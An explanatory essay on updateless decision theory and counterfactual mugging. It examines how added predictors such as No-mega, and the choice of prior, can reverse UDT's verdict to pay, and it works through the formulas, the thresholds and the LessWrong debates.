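# Updateless Decision Theory and Counterfactual Mugging: Does Dependence on a Prior Make the Answer Arbitrary or Exploitable?

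## Counterfactual mugging and the updateless answer

Under most standard decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed, then chooses the action with the best expected outcome. Updateless decision theory (UDT) skips the update. The agent uses the beliefs it held before observing anything to choose the best overall plan for responding to whatever it might observe, then does what that plan prescribes for what it actually observes.

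In everyday problems the two ways of choosing lead to the same actions. Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in which they come apart.

### The problem

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on LessWrong, the web forum where most of the early debate about UDT took place. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed tails, so it is asking the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what the agent would do when asked, even if it never asks. The problem is whether the agent should pay.

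Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn it a reputation or a better deal next time. It first hears of the game after the toss, so it had no chance to commit in advance. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so an agent that accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics cannot justify paying by pointing to a large share of worlds where the coin fell the other way and a copy of the agent collected the money. In the actual world, paying costs $100 and gains the agent nothing.

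### Two ways to do the sum

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before any observation. Here the agent assigns 0.5 to each of two worlds, heads and tails. It forms its *posterior* by conditioning on what it observes, which means setting the probabilities of excluded worlds to 0 and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1. After Omega reports that the coin landed tails, the agent assigns probability 1 to tails and 0 to heads.

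A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Omega's game, the agent decides only what to do if Omega asks for money, so the two possible policies are to pay when asked and to refuse when asked.

*Utility* is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility equals dollars, a 50% chance of $10 has an expected utility of 5. We can also treat utility as equal to dollars in Omega's game.

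An *updateful* agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior. It knows the coin landed tails, so it compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, and then does what that policy prescribes for the observation at hand. Its sum for paying is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and its sum for refusing is $0, so it pays.

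| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected under the prior | Expected after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless answer depends on the prior, but it holds for a wide range of priors. If the coin were biased, paying would still have a higher expected value than refusing as long as the prior probability of heads was more than 1 in 101. An agent whose prior gave heads a probability of 0 would calculate an expected value of −$100 for paying and refuse, and it would still be following UDT exactly.

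The two methods rarely disagree because what happens in each world usually depends only on what the agent actually does in that world. The prior expected utility of a policy is then a sum of separate terms, one for each observation, and the agent maximizes the total by maximizing each term on its own. An updateful agent does exactly this when it conditions on the observation and picks the best action. In counterfactual mugging, the terms are no longer separate, because Omega's payoff in the heads world depends on what the agent would do in the tails world. The value of paying on tails is therefore spread over both worlds, and conditioning on tails leaves out the larger part, which comes from the heads world.

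### Why causal and evidential agents refuse

The two best-known decision theories, causal and evidential, are both updateful, but they differ over what it means for an outcome to depend on an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that in causal decision theory the dependence must be causal, not merely evidential, so an agent should consider what its action would bring about. In evidential decision theory, an agent should consider what its action would be a sign of, and choose the action it would be gladdest to learn it had taken.

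Newcomb's problem is the usual illustration. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or just the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. A causal agent takes both, since its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

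MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two rules side by side. With U for utility, D for the decision and Obs for what the agent has observed, an agent scores each action d as follows:

Causal: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

Evidential: E[U | D = d, Obs]

The "do" marks an action set from outside, which cuts its link with the agent's character and so with any prediction of the action. In Omega's game, the important term is Obs, which both formulas share. When Obs is "tails", the agent already knows that the $10,000 won't arrive, so paying can neither cause it to arrive nor be evidence that it will. Both formulas therefore give −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing.

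LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential agents can still reach UDT's conclusion without giving up updating if Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation of the agent. An agent who hears Omega's request might then wonder whether it is itself the simulation. If it is, the coin may really have landed heads, and its answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000. The usual discussion sets this possibility aside, and Nesov's wording does not require a simulation that could have experiences of its own.

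### Wei Dai's rule

Wei Dai (2009) proposed the theory later named "updateless decision theory" (UDT) on the same forum, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had been describing a "timeless" theory there but had not yet published it, so Dai set out to combine ideas from the forum's discussions with some of his own. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's problem to 19 March 2009 and Dai's post to 13 August.

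Dai asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. It cares about how certain programs run, and these programs stand for the ways the world might be. Some of them contain the algorithm itself, or something that predicts it. For each possible output Y, the algorithm forms a probability P_Y(E) that the programs would run in the way E if it returned Y on input X. It then returns the output Y* for which the sum

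Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

is largest, where the sum runs over every E. The input tells the algorithm which of its outputs it is now choosing. It does not strike any program off the list. If a program would run the same way whatever the algorithm returned on X, then it adds the same amount to every option and the algorithm can ignore it, but nothing requires the algorithm to set its probability to zero.

Counterfactual mugging is Dai's first example. He writes it as a short program in which the algorithm starts with $100 and a predictor inspects it on the side of the coin where it might be rewarded. An algorithm that pays ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always ends up with $100. The $4,950 difference matches Nesov's figure. Dai adds that the prediction need not be perfect, only sufficiently better than one that ignores the algorithm's choice. With Nesov's stakes,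 paying has the higher average if it raises the chance of receiving the $10,000 on heads by more than one percentage point.

A second example in the post addresses the worry that an agent who never updates cannot learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the algorithm must state the probability that the next ball is red. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would state the same probabilities. So an updateless agent does respond to evidence, because the best policy prescribes different actions for different observations, but it still counts the worlds that the evidence rules out.

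In February 2010 Dai repaired a flaw in the rule. The first version chooses one output at a time, and this can leave an agent out of step with itself. LessWrong gives the following case. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but the agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other side of the coin. An agent that thinks it more than two-thirds likely that it would take the $10 on the other side does best, by the first version, to take the $10 on this side too. The repaired version, UDT1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and always takes the $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions with some care. In slightly simpler notation than his, with w for a possible world, P for the prior and π for a policy, the repaired rule is

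π* = the policy π that maximises Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

after which the agent, on observing o, does π*(o). An updateful agent would put P(w | o), the posterior, where this formula has P(w). In counterfactual mugging only one observation calls for a decision, so both of Dai's versions pay.

### The case for paying

The formula's recommendation to pay still needs a justification. The main justification offered is that an agent who knew of the game before the toss would have seen a deal worth $4,950 on average and looked for a way to bind itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. With such a contract even an updateful agent pays, because $100 is less than $1,000. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that an agent who can commit in advance should do so, and disagree only about the agent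 who never got the chance.

Whether a causal agent will commit to paying depends on when it gets the chance. If Omega's prediction rests on a scan, the agent will commit before the scan, because its commitment then affects what Omega finds. After the scan but before the toss, it will decline, because the prediction is already fixed and committing can only lose it money. An evidential agent will commit at any point until it learns how the coin fell. Both agents therefore sometimes want their later selves to pay, but those later selves will refuse. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, and an agent able to rewrite its own decision rule would have a motive to remove it. A UDT agent avoids it from the start by doing what it would have committed to, whether or not it ever had the opportunity to commit.

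One commenter under Nesov's post argues for paying by considering the case where the coin lands the other way. Omega tells someone that it would have given them $10,000, but it predicted that they would refuse to pay if asked. Anyone in that position would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, this case was exactly as likely as the one in which Omega asks for money, so the commenter concludes that people should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed, so the two cases are no longer equally likely, and that there is no next round.

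That reply has more force here than in some of the problems that defenders of UDT compare with this one. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes and can expect about $11,000, while an agent that acts as it would have committed to act can expect about $990,000. That agent nearly always gets the million, whereas an agent who pays Omega ends up $100 poorer and the gain goes to a version of itself that the coin toss ruled out. Pointing to who ends up with the money is therefore a good argument in the transparent-box case, but it doesn't carry over to an agent who already knows the coin landed tails.

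In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that needs no supernatural predictor and that they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who understands how Alice thinks, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents, which she accepts because the same policy would have reduced her loss if the card had been high. Most people would recognise this as a normal consequence of keeping secrets.

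The two sides disagree about whether to judge the choice from the agent's standpoint at the time of decision or from an earlier one. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the time of decision, and someone who accepts that requirement will say that agents aren't bound by commitments they never made. A defender of UDT judges the choice from the earlier standpoint, so what the agent believed then matters a good deal.

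### Where the one-half comes from

Another LessWrong post from 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, raises the question of where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. They come from Omega telling the agent that the coin was fair, which is itself something the agent observed. The $4,950 figure is based on a prior that ignores how the coin fell but already includes Omega, its honesty, its stakes and its rules. A fully updateless agent would have to use the probabilities it held before it had heard of Omega. Demski and Garrabrant make the related point that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise.

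Nesov's calculation omits all this. It takes the prior from the problem description and gives no probability to anything else. This is often harmless, because worlds that treat payers and refusers alike add the same amount to the expected value of both policies. However probable those worlds are, they shrink the $4,950 expected advantage of paying without changing its sign. The shortcut fails if the prior also gives probability to worlds that treat payers and refusers differently, such as one where another predictor rewards agents who would refuse to pay Omega.

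## How an added predictor reverses the answer

### No-mega and the box

In a comment on Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*, Caspian described such a predictor in a "counterfactual anti-mugging". An agent meets No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega explains Omega's game, then predicts what the agent would have done if it had never met No-mega and Omega had asked it for $100. No-mega gives the agent $10,000 if it would have refused and nothing if it would have paid. No-mega asks no questions and offers no choices, so the agent has nothing left to decide when they meet.

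An agent that was sure of meeting No-mega and never Omega would do better as a refuser. In Caspian's next case, which is harder, a magic box has a number p written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. If Omega comes out, it tosses a fair coin and plays the usual game. The agent can commit to a policy before opening the box, and Caspian asks what it should do.

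It can't collect from both predictors. Paying Omega only if Omega really comes out may sound like a way to manage it, but that is exactly the case No-mega makes its prediction about. A policy has a single entry for the observation "Omega asks for $100", and both predictors base their payments on that entry. The two sums are

Pay: (1 − p) × $4,950 + p × $0

Refuse: (1 − p) × $0 + p × $10,000

Paying is better when 4,950(1 − p) is greater than 10,000p, that is, when p is below 99/299, or about 0.331. A UDT agent therefore pays if the probability that No-mega is in the box is below about one third, and refuses if it is higher.

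A later comment in the thread does the same calculation and gets 9/29, about 0.310. The commenter counts in thousands of dollars and correctly enters Omega's prize as 10, but enters the agent's $100 payment as 1 instead of 0.1. The error barely changes the threshold and doesn't affect the commenter's main point, that the answer depends on p and the usual explanations of why UDT pays are "incomplete and misleading".

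Yudkowsky replied to Caspian that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega, so he would get the $10,000 only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega. In UDT's terms, this depends on whether No-mega is in the prior. An agent whose prior gives No-mega no probability will choose to pay Omega, and will get nothing if No-mega turns up. In the box case, the agent reads p before it commits, so it can take No-mega into account.

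In November 2020, a LessWrong post used the same idea without the box. Its writer had never been comfortable with handing over $100 for no real gain, and proposed keeping the money while still following UDT by denying that UDT recommends paying. The post argues that there are three possibilities to consider before the agent hears about the game: Omega exists and the coin lands heads, Omega exists and the coin lands tails, or there is instead a "Nomega" who pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega.

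| World | Prior probability | Commit to paying | Don't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.5 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

This is Caspian's box with p set to one half, well above the threshold of 0.331, so a UDT agent with this prior refuses to pay. Refusing is right given these probabilities, because refusers average about twice as much as payers. The table therefore undermines the unqualified claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging.

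### Why meeting Omega does not settle it

No-mega still matters when Omega asks for the money, even though the agent by then has excellent evidence that it is dealing with Omega and not with No-mega. In Caspian's box the two predictors never appear together, but No-mega pays according to what the agent would have done if it had met Omega. One commenter under Nesov's post argued that Omega should mostly determine the decision, because "I see Omega" must be much more probable than "I see Omega, and No-mega is also watching". This wrongly assumes that No-mega has to be watching the same game. Another commenter in the thread traced their own mistake to assuming that a response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists.

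A UDT agent counts both the No-mega world and the heads world because its choice affects what happens in them, even though its observations rule them out. Suppose the number on the box is 0.4, and Omega comes out, reports tails and asks for $100. The better policy then depends on which of these facts the agent takes as given when it calculates expected value.

| What the agent takes as given | Pay | Refuse | Better policy |
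|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number on the box | $2,970 | $4,000 | Refuse |
| Omega came out | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Omega came out and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

With this box, the agent pays only if it updates on Omega's arrival but not on the coin. A 2016 LessWrong thread, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, presents this as a dilemma. If the agent updates when it meets Omega, the person who started the thread asks, why shouldn't it also update on the coin? And if it doesn't update on meeting Omega, nobody has shown that the best policy under its original prior includes paying. One reply was that an agent with a sufficiently broad prior would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. The questioner accepted this but was surprised that so many people said UDT pays without mentioning that condition.

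### The outside incentive

An agent's actual prior would cover far more than two predictors. If it "already contains all possibilities within itself", as Demski and Garrabrant put it, then it includes No-mega and every other being who might care how the agent treats Omega.

We can put all of them into one term. Let w now stand for the prior probability of Omega's game, covering both sides of the coin. Let B, the outside incentive, be the prior-weighted gain or loss, from all possibilities other than Omega's game, of being an agent who pays Omega. In symbols, with v for a world outside Omega's game,

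B = Σ P(v) × [U(v, pay) − U(v, refuse)]

and a UDT agent pays when

4,950w + B > 0

Worlds that treat payers and refusers alike contribute nothing to B. Nesov's original calculation has w = 1 and B = 0. In Caspian's box, w is 1 − p and B is −10,000p. In the 2020 table, w is 0.5 and B is −$5,000, so the total is −$2,525 and the agent refuses.

The formula shows that No-mega can reverse the answer even if it is improbable. If No-mega has prior probability q and nothing else contributes to B, the agent refuses when 10,000q is more than 4,950w, so a q just under half of w is enough. An agent that gave Omega's game a prior probability of one in a million would refuse if it gave No-mega one in two million. With Caspian's stakes, equal odds also favour refusing, because No-mega pays refusers every time, while Omega's reward for being willing to pay comes only on heads. One commenter's reply under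 Nesov's post, that the two predictors are about equally likely to exist, therefore doesn't answer the objection.

Abram Demski gives another example in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024). Suppose an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy for other worlds agrees with updateful decision theory. A UDT agent with this prior will refuse to pay Omega on Earth if the lizards' reward is large enough. The lizards reward a general way of choosing that includes refusing Omega, so unlike No-mega, they need not care about Omega in particular.

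The reward needed to make the agent refuse depends on w. If Omega's game had the other 50% of the prior, the lizards would have to offer more than $4,950. That would be a strange prior, though, since hardly anyone expects to meet Omega. If the prior probability of Omega's game is one in a thousand, then 4,950w is only $4.95, and a $10 reward from the lizards is enough to make the agent refuse. Lowering w reduces the prior expected value of Omega's offer but not that of the lizards' offer. Demski says that anyone who claims UDT pays is assuming that nothing else in the prior would sway it, which he calls "quite a large assumption".

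B can also be positive. A commenter in the original thread invented a MetaOmega who gives the agent $10,000 if and only if No-mega would have given it nothing. MetaOmega therefore rewards payers, and if it is exactly as probable as No-mega, their contributions cancel and B returns to zero. The formula doesn't determine how far a reasonable prior would produce such cancellation, because that depends on which worlds deserve more weight.

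### Making any policy come out best

No-mega favours refusing, but the same device works for any policy in any decision problem. Suppose one policy does best under a prior P, and the expected utility of another policy, the target, falls short of it by D. We add a world with probability q in which an agent gets M if it has the target policy and nothing otherwise. We then multiply all the old probabilities by 1 − q so that the total is still 1.

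In the old worlds, the target still trails the best policy, but scaling has reduced the gap to (1 − q)D. The new world gives the target a lead of qM. The target comes out ahead when

qM > (1 − q)D, which is the same as q > D/(M + D)

No other policy can do as well, because none did better than the old best in the old worlds and none gets anything in the new one. The scaling also preserves the old worlds' relative probabilities, so the agent still regards Omega's coin as fair and Omega as honest, and the answer changes only because of the new world.

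In Nesov's version of the game, refusing falls short of paying by $4,950. The probability that the added world needs then depends on how much it pays refusers:

| Reward for refusing (M) | Probability needed (q) |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | more than 33% |
| $1 million | more than 0.49% |
| $1 billion | more than about 0.0005% |

The top row is Caspian's box again. Further down, the added world can be less and less likely as long as it offers more.

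### Bounded and unbounded utility

Whether this trade can go on forever depends on the agent's utility function. Treating utility as equal to dollars was a harmless simplification when the largest prize was $10,000. But if utility equals dollars for every sum of money, there is no limit to how much the agent can value an outcome.

Suppose first that utility is bounded, and let R be the difference in utility between the best possible outcome and the worst. No added world can then separate two policies by more than R, so making the target policy best requires giving new worlds at least D/(R + D) of the prior, however that share is divided among them. Since D can't be larger than R either, a single world with a probability just over one half is always enough. Every policy is therefore still best under some prior, but a sufficiently small change to a given prior can't change which policy is best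 if that policy leads by a clear margin.

For Omega's game this protection is fairly weak. Suppose R is worth $1 billion to the agent. If the agent is certain to be in Omega's game, D is $4,950, and the added worlds need a total probability of about one in 200,000 to reverse the answer. But if Omega's game has a prior probability of one in a million and nothing else in the prior matters, D falls to about half a cent, and the added worlds need a total probability of only about one in 200 billion.

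Demski describes a further effect of bounded utility in his replies to comments on the essay, posted on LessWrong as *In defense of open minded UDT*. The lizards might reward behaviour in many worlds besides Earth. If utility is bounded, they have a limited amount of reward to spread over all those worlds, so arguably less of it depends on what the agent does on Earth. He adds that they could avoid this dilution by rewarding only agents who refuse counterfactual muggings in every other world. An agent that paid Omega even once would then lose the entire reward.

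If utility is unbounded, then for any probability q above zero for the added world, some payment M is large enough to reverse the answer. If q is one in a million, refusers must receive a little under $4.95 billion in the added world, and the amount rises as q falls.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) illustrates this problem with a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger. Pascal's utility is unbounded and measured in days of happy life, and his wallet is worth one such day. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and would keep a promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands it over. The same arithmetic applies to No-mega's offer, though Pascal, unlike the agent in that case, meets the person making the promise.

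Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a better defence. When the mugger raises his offer from 10 times the contents of the wallet to 2,000 times, Pascal answers that the mugger is much less likely to deliver the larger sum. If an agent's probabilities always fell faster than the rewards rose, enormous promises would carry little weight. But they don't always fall that fast under a *universal prior*, a widely discussed kind of prior that gives every computable hypothesis some weight and favours those with shorter programs. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, for such priors, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. The proof constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

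de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, draws the consequence for choosing between policies. If an agent has such a prior, and its utility function is computable, unbounded and depends only on what the agent perceives, then expected utility gives it no way to rank policies at all. A UDT agent of this sort would have a worse problem than sensitivity to No-mega, because its sums for paying and refusing would have no definite values to compare. de Blanc lists several ways out, including a smaller set of hypotheses and a utility function that no program can compute, but suggests that the simplest may be to use a bounded utility function.

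### What the construction proves

The construction proves that for every policy there is some prior under which that policy is best. This is easily confused with the much stronger claim that a single prior makes every policy best, which the construction does not prove. With Caspian's box, paying is better if the box is marked 0.2 and refusing is better if it is marked 0.4. There is no number at which both are better, although they tie if the box is marked exactly 99/299.

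Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward using a universal prior over all computable environments. AIXI updates on what it observes, so it isn't a UDT agent, but it also relies on a prior to determine which policy is best. They prove that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. Each policy needs its own prior, which gives a great deal of probability to a world that punishes any departure from that policy. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so the result doesn't depend on astronomical prizes.

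Leike and Hutter also construct a single prior, the indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal. If the agent lives for m steps and has two possible actions at each, the prior scrambles its actions with a random string of m bits before they can affect anything. All the strings are equally likely, so every policy has the same expected results and is optimal only because all policies tie. They regard the construction as unnatural, partly because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and partly because it stops working if the agent's lifetime is extended.

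Another of Leike and Hutter's proofs uses "buddy environments". A buddy environment for a policy follows a given history up to the point where that policy diverges from another. It then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that takes the favoured policy's next action, and nothing to an agent that doesn't. A computer program can describe such an environment even if no program could compute the policy it favours. A universal prior therefore contains buddies for every policy from the start, without a critic having to add them. Which policy comes out best depends on how much weight each buddy has. No-mega resembles a buddy environment for refusers, except that it responds to what the agent would have done elsewhere rather than to what the agent does.

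UDT can therefore recommend any policy, given a suitable prior. But an agent with a particular prior still has a definite answer as long as the expected utilities have definite values, because it can compare them and will find that one policy is best or that several are tied.

### Three charges against UDT

Critics of UDT's dependence on a prior may be making any of three objections, and the proof supports some much more strongly than others.

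The first objection is that the answer varies with the prior. It does, as the threshold for Caspian's box shows, but this alone is a weak criticism. Whether to carry an umbrella varies with the probability of rain, and nobody thinks this makes the decision arbitrary. The dependence does mean that the claim "UDT pays in counterfactual mugging" is incomplete until someone specifies the agent's prior.

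A more serious objection is that reasonable standards for choosing a prior leave the answer open, because they don't determine whether 4,950w + B is positive or negative. The construction can't show this, because it builds a prior to favour a policy chosen in advance, whether or not anyone should hold that prior. The 2020 post does offer an argument of the right kind. It treats Omega and Nomega as equally likely on the grounds that there is no firm basis for favouring either. But the result depends on that even split, and a prior that made Nomega 40% as likely as Omega would have favoured paying. The post also acknowledges an intuition that Omega is more likely, with no way to make it precise.

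The third charge is that an adversary can exploit the dependence. To do so, an adversary would have to change what the agent does and profit from the change at the agent's expense. No-mega does neither. It gives money away and gets nothing back, and with p at 0.4, an agent who refuses Omega can expect $1,030 more than one who pays. An agent with an arbitrary prior could still be safe from exploitation if nobody else knew the prior or could influence it. Even a faultless prior might leave an agent vulnerable to someone who knew it well enough to work out which threats and promises the agent would take seriously.

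## Whether the added predictor belongs to the problem

Nesov's original description of counterfactual mugging doesn't mention No-mega. A defender of the usual answer can therefore accept every calculation so far and still object that adding No-mega creates a different problem. On this view, UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, whatever it does in a problem with a second predictor.

### The "proves too much" reply

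Nesov made this reply himself in the comments under the 2020 post. The post's argument "proves too much", he wrote, because the same trick works on any thought experiment. Someone could just as well invent a Nomega who pays $50,000 to agents who do commit to paying Omega. Someone could invent another who rewards defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated, and a third who rewards cooperation. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

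1. If critics may add predictors that a problem's description doesn't mention, they can force any verdict on an agent that cares about what happens in other possible worlds.
2. They can do this in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma as easily as in counterfactual mugging.
3. A thought experiment in which critics can force any verdict tests nothing.
4. These thought experiments do test decision theories.
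5. So we should read their descriptions as excluding predictors that they don't mention.

The first two steps are correct. If we add the $50,000 predictor to the 2020 table and scale down the probabilities of the other worlds, paying is best again once the new predictor's probability exceeds about 4.8%. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box beats taking two by $979,000 on average. A second predictor who gave $1 billion to anyone disposed to take both boxes would reverse that if we assigned it a probability of just under 0.1%.

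The third step is weaker. Caspian's box contains a second predictor and still tests UDT, because the number on the box determines the answer. A critic can't fairly add a predictor without saying so and then report the result as UDT's answer to Nesov's problem. Requiring everyone to state the prior along with the problem is enough to prevent this.

Still, theorists usually read descriptions the way Nesov recommends. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a close relative of UDT and compare it with its rivals by giving each agent "the simplest possible world-models that accurately capture a given dilemma". They acknowledge that a real agent's model would have a variable for every one of its beliefs. A commenter under the 2020 post defended the practice by noting that when we model an experiment, we leave out the possibility that a refrigerator will fall from the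 sky onto the apparatus. For UDT, the equivalent is a funding agency that will pay for the experiment only if the results suit it, and unscrupulous experimenters who know this. The agency never enters the laboratory, but it affects what happens there, much as No-mega affects an agent that never meets it. The commenter thought that a model should normally leave out both the refrigerator and the agency, though either could happen.

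The comments under *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* give a reason for simplifying like this. One reader asked why anybody should contemplate a scenario that will never occur, and likened it to a line of code that can never run. Another replied that the quickest way to find the fault in a principle is to try to break it with bizarre cases, since ordinary ones contain too many distractions. A third described such problems as everyday situations taken to extremes, with 100% trust in the other party and zero chance of a repeat. Excluding No-mega could be seen as setting one more factor, the outside incentive, to zero.

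This is a sensible account of what Nesov's problem is for, but it gives no reason to dismiss No-mega as too contrived. No-mega is also a bizarre case built to find the fault in a principle. If Omega is admissible on those grounds, then so is No-mega, provided that we treat it as a separate problem.

The 2020 post's writer gave Nesov a different answer, that the cases aren't parallel. Adding a random god to the Prisoner's Dilemma creates something like Pascal's wager, which we should ignore. In counterfactual mugging, however, committing to pay Omega is already a wager on a particular god, and the agent should ignore that one too and not commit. Nesov replied that this makes refusal the default, but an agent that maximises expected utility has no default. It works out the value of each option and takes the larger, regardless of which option would leave things as they were.

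Nesov is right about defaults, but the writer had noticed a real difference between the cases. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes everything it has observed as given, including that no rival predictor is present. This excludes the rival but leaves UDT's reason for taking only the opaque box, because the agent hasn't seen inside it. If an agent facing Omega does the same, it excludes the rival, No-mega, but also the $10,000. To exclude No-mega and still pay, it has to take some of its observations as given and not others.

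### Updating on Omega but not on the coin

The person who started the 2016 thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* pressed this point against a commenter who gave the standard defence. The commenter said that readers agree to disregard other situations, and that the story makes Omega trustworthy so that an agent who believes it will give those situations no weight. The questioner replied that the agent comes to believe Omega only after meeting it, which leads back to the earlier dilemma. If the agent updates on Omega, it needs a reason not to update on the coin, which it hears about in the same conversation. If it updates on neither, it has only its original prior.

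The 2020 table shows how much depends on whether the added predictor belongs to the problem. The agent can evaluate the two policies from three standpoints, which differ only in how much of its knowledge it sets aside.

| What the agent takes as given | Heads | Tails | Nomega | Pay | Refuse | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega exists and the coin landed tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
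| Omega exists | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |

An agent could also remember that the coin didn't land heads but forget that Omega exists, though nobody seems to recommend this fourth combination. Tails then has a probability of one third and Nomega two thirds, and the expected value of refusing is about $6,700 higher than that of paying. So only one of the four ways to keep or forget the two facts favours paying.

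As with Caspian's box marked 0.4, an agent refuses under both the updateful rule and the updateless rule applied in full. It pays only under a third rule, by which it keeps its knowledge that it faces Omega but sets aside how the coin landed. A defender of paying needs this middle standpoint only when the full prior favours refusing. If Nomega's probability were below 0.331, the bottom row would favour paying too, and a defender could rely on the original prior.

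### Could Omega prove that its rival was never possible?

Omega may not be able to settle the matter within the story by proving to the agent that it has no rival. Nesov and another member of LessWrong argued about this in 2010. The other member, who called the rival Upsilon, imagined two scenarios. In the first, Omega appears, gives convincing proof that it is trustworthy and that Upsilon doesn't exist, and then asks for the money. In the second, Upsilon appears, gives convincing proof that Omega doesn't exist, and pays according to what the agent would have done in the first scenario. An agent that would pay Omega because of its proof loses Upsilon's payment in the second scenario, even though nobody has deceived it, since Upsilon really is absent from the first.

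Nesov replied that Omega would have to prove something stronger, that Upsilon *couldn't* exist, meaning that it exists in none of the possible worlds, or in so few that they don't matter. He also thought no observation could establish this. An updateless agent can use observations to find out which situations its choice controls and to settle logical questions it hadn't yet worked out, but an observation can't make a possible world impossible. The other member objected that by this reasoning Omega couldn't have considered the heads world either, since heads contradicts what happened. Nesov answered that heads and tails belong to two slightly different worlds, and the agent cares about both. The same is true of a world with Omega and a world with Upsilon.

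The other member concluded that Omega would have to prove that the agent's own prior had made Upsilon less likely than Omega all along, and called this "a very tall order". It is, but the idea is coherent, because a prior is a mathematical object and an agent may not have worked out everything that follows from its own. With Caspian's stakes, and nothing else in the prior affecting the decision, Omega would only have to show that the rival was less than 0.495 times as probable as Omega's game. But if the agent's prior is the one in the 2020 table, that claim is false, and an honest Omega can't prove or even assert it.

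Nesov's point therefore counts against the standard defence in the 2016 thread. Omega's trustworthiness can make the agent certain that No-mega isn't in its world, but No-mega doesn't have to be there to matter. Only a stipulation about the prior removes No-mega, and that stipulation has to come from whoever poses the problem, not from Omega.

### What could pick out the middle standpoint

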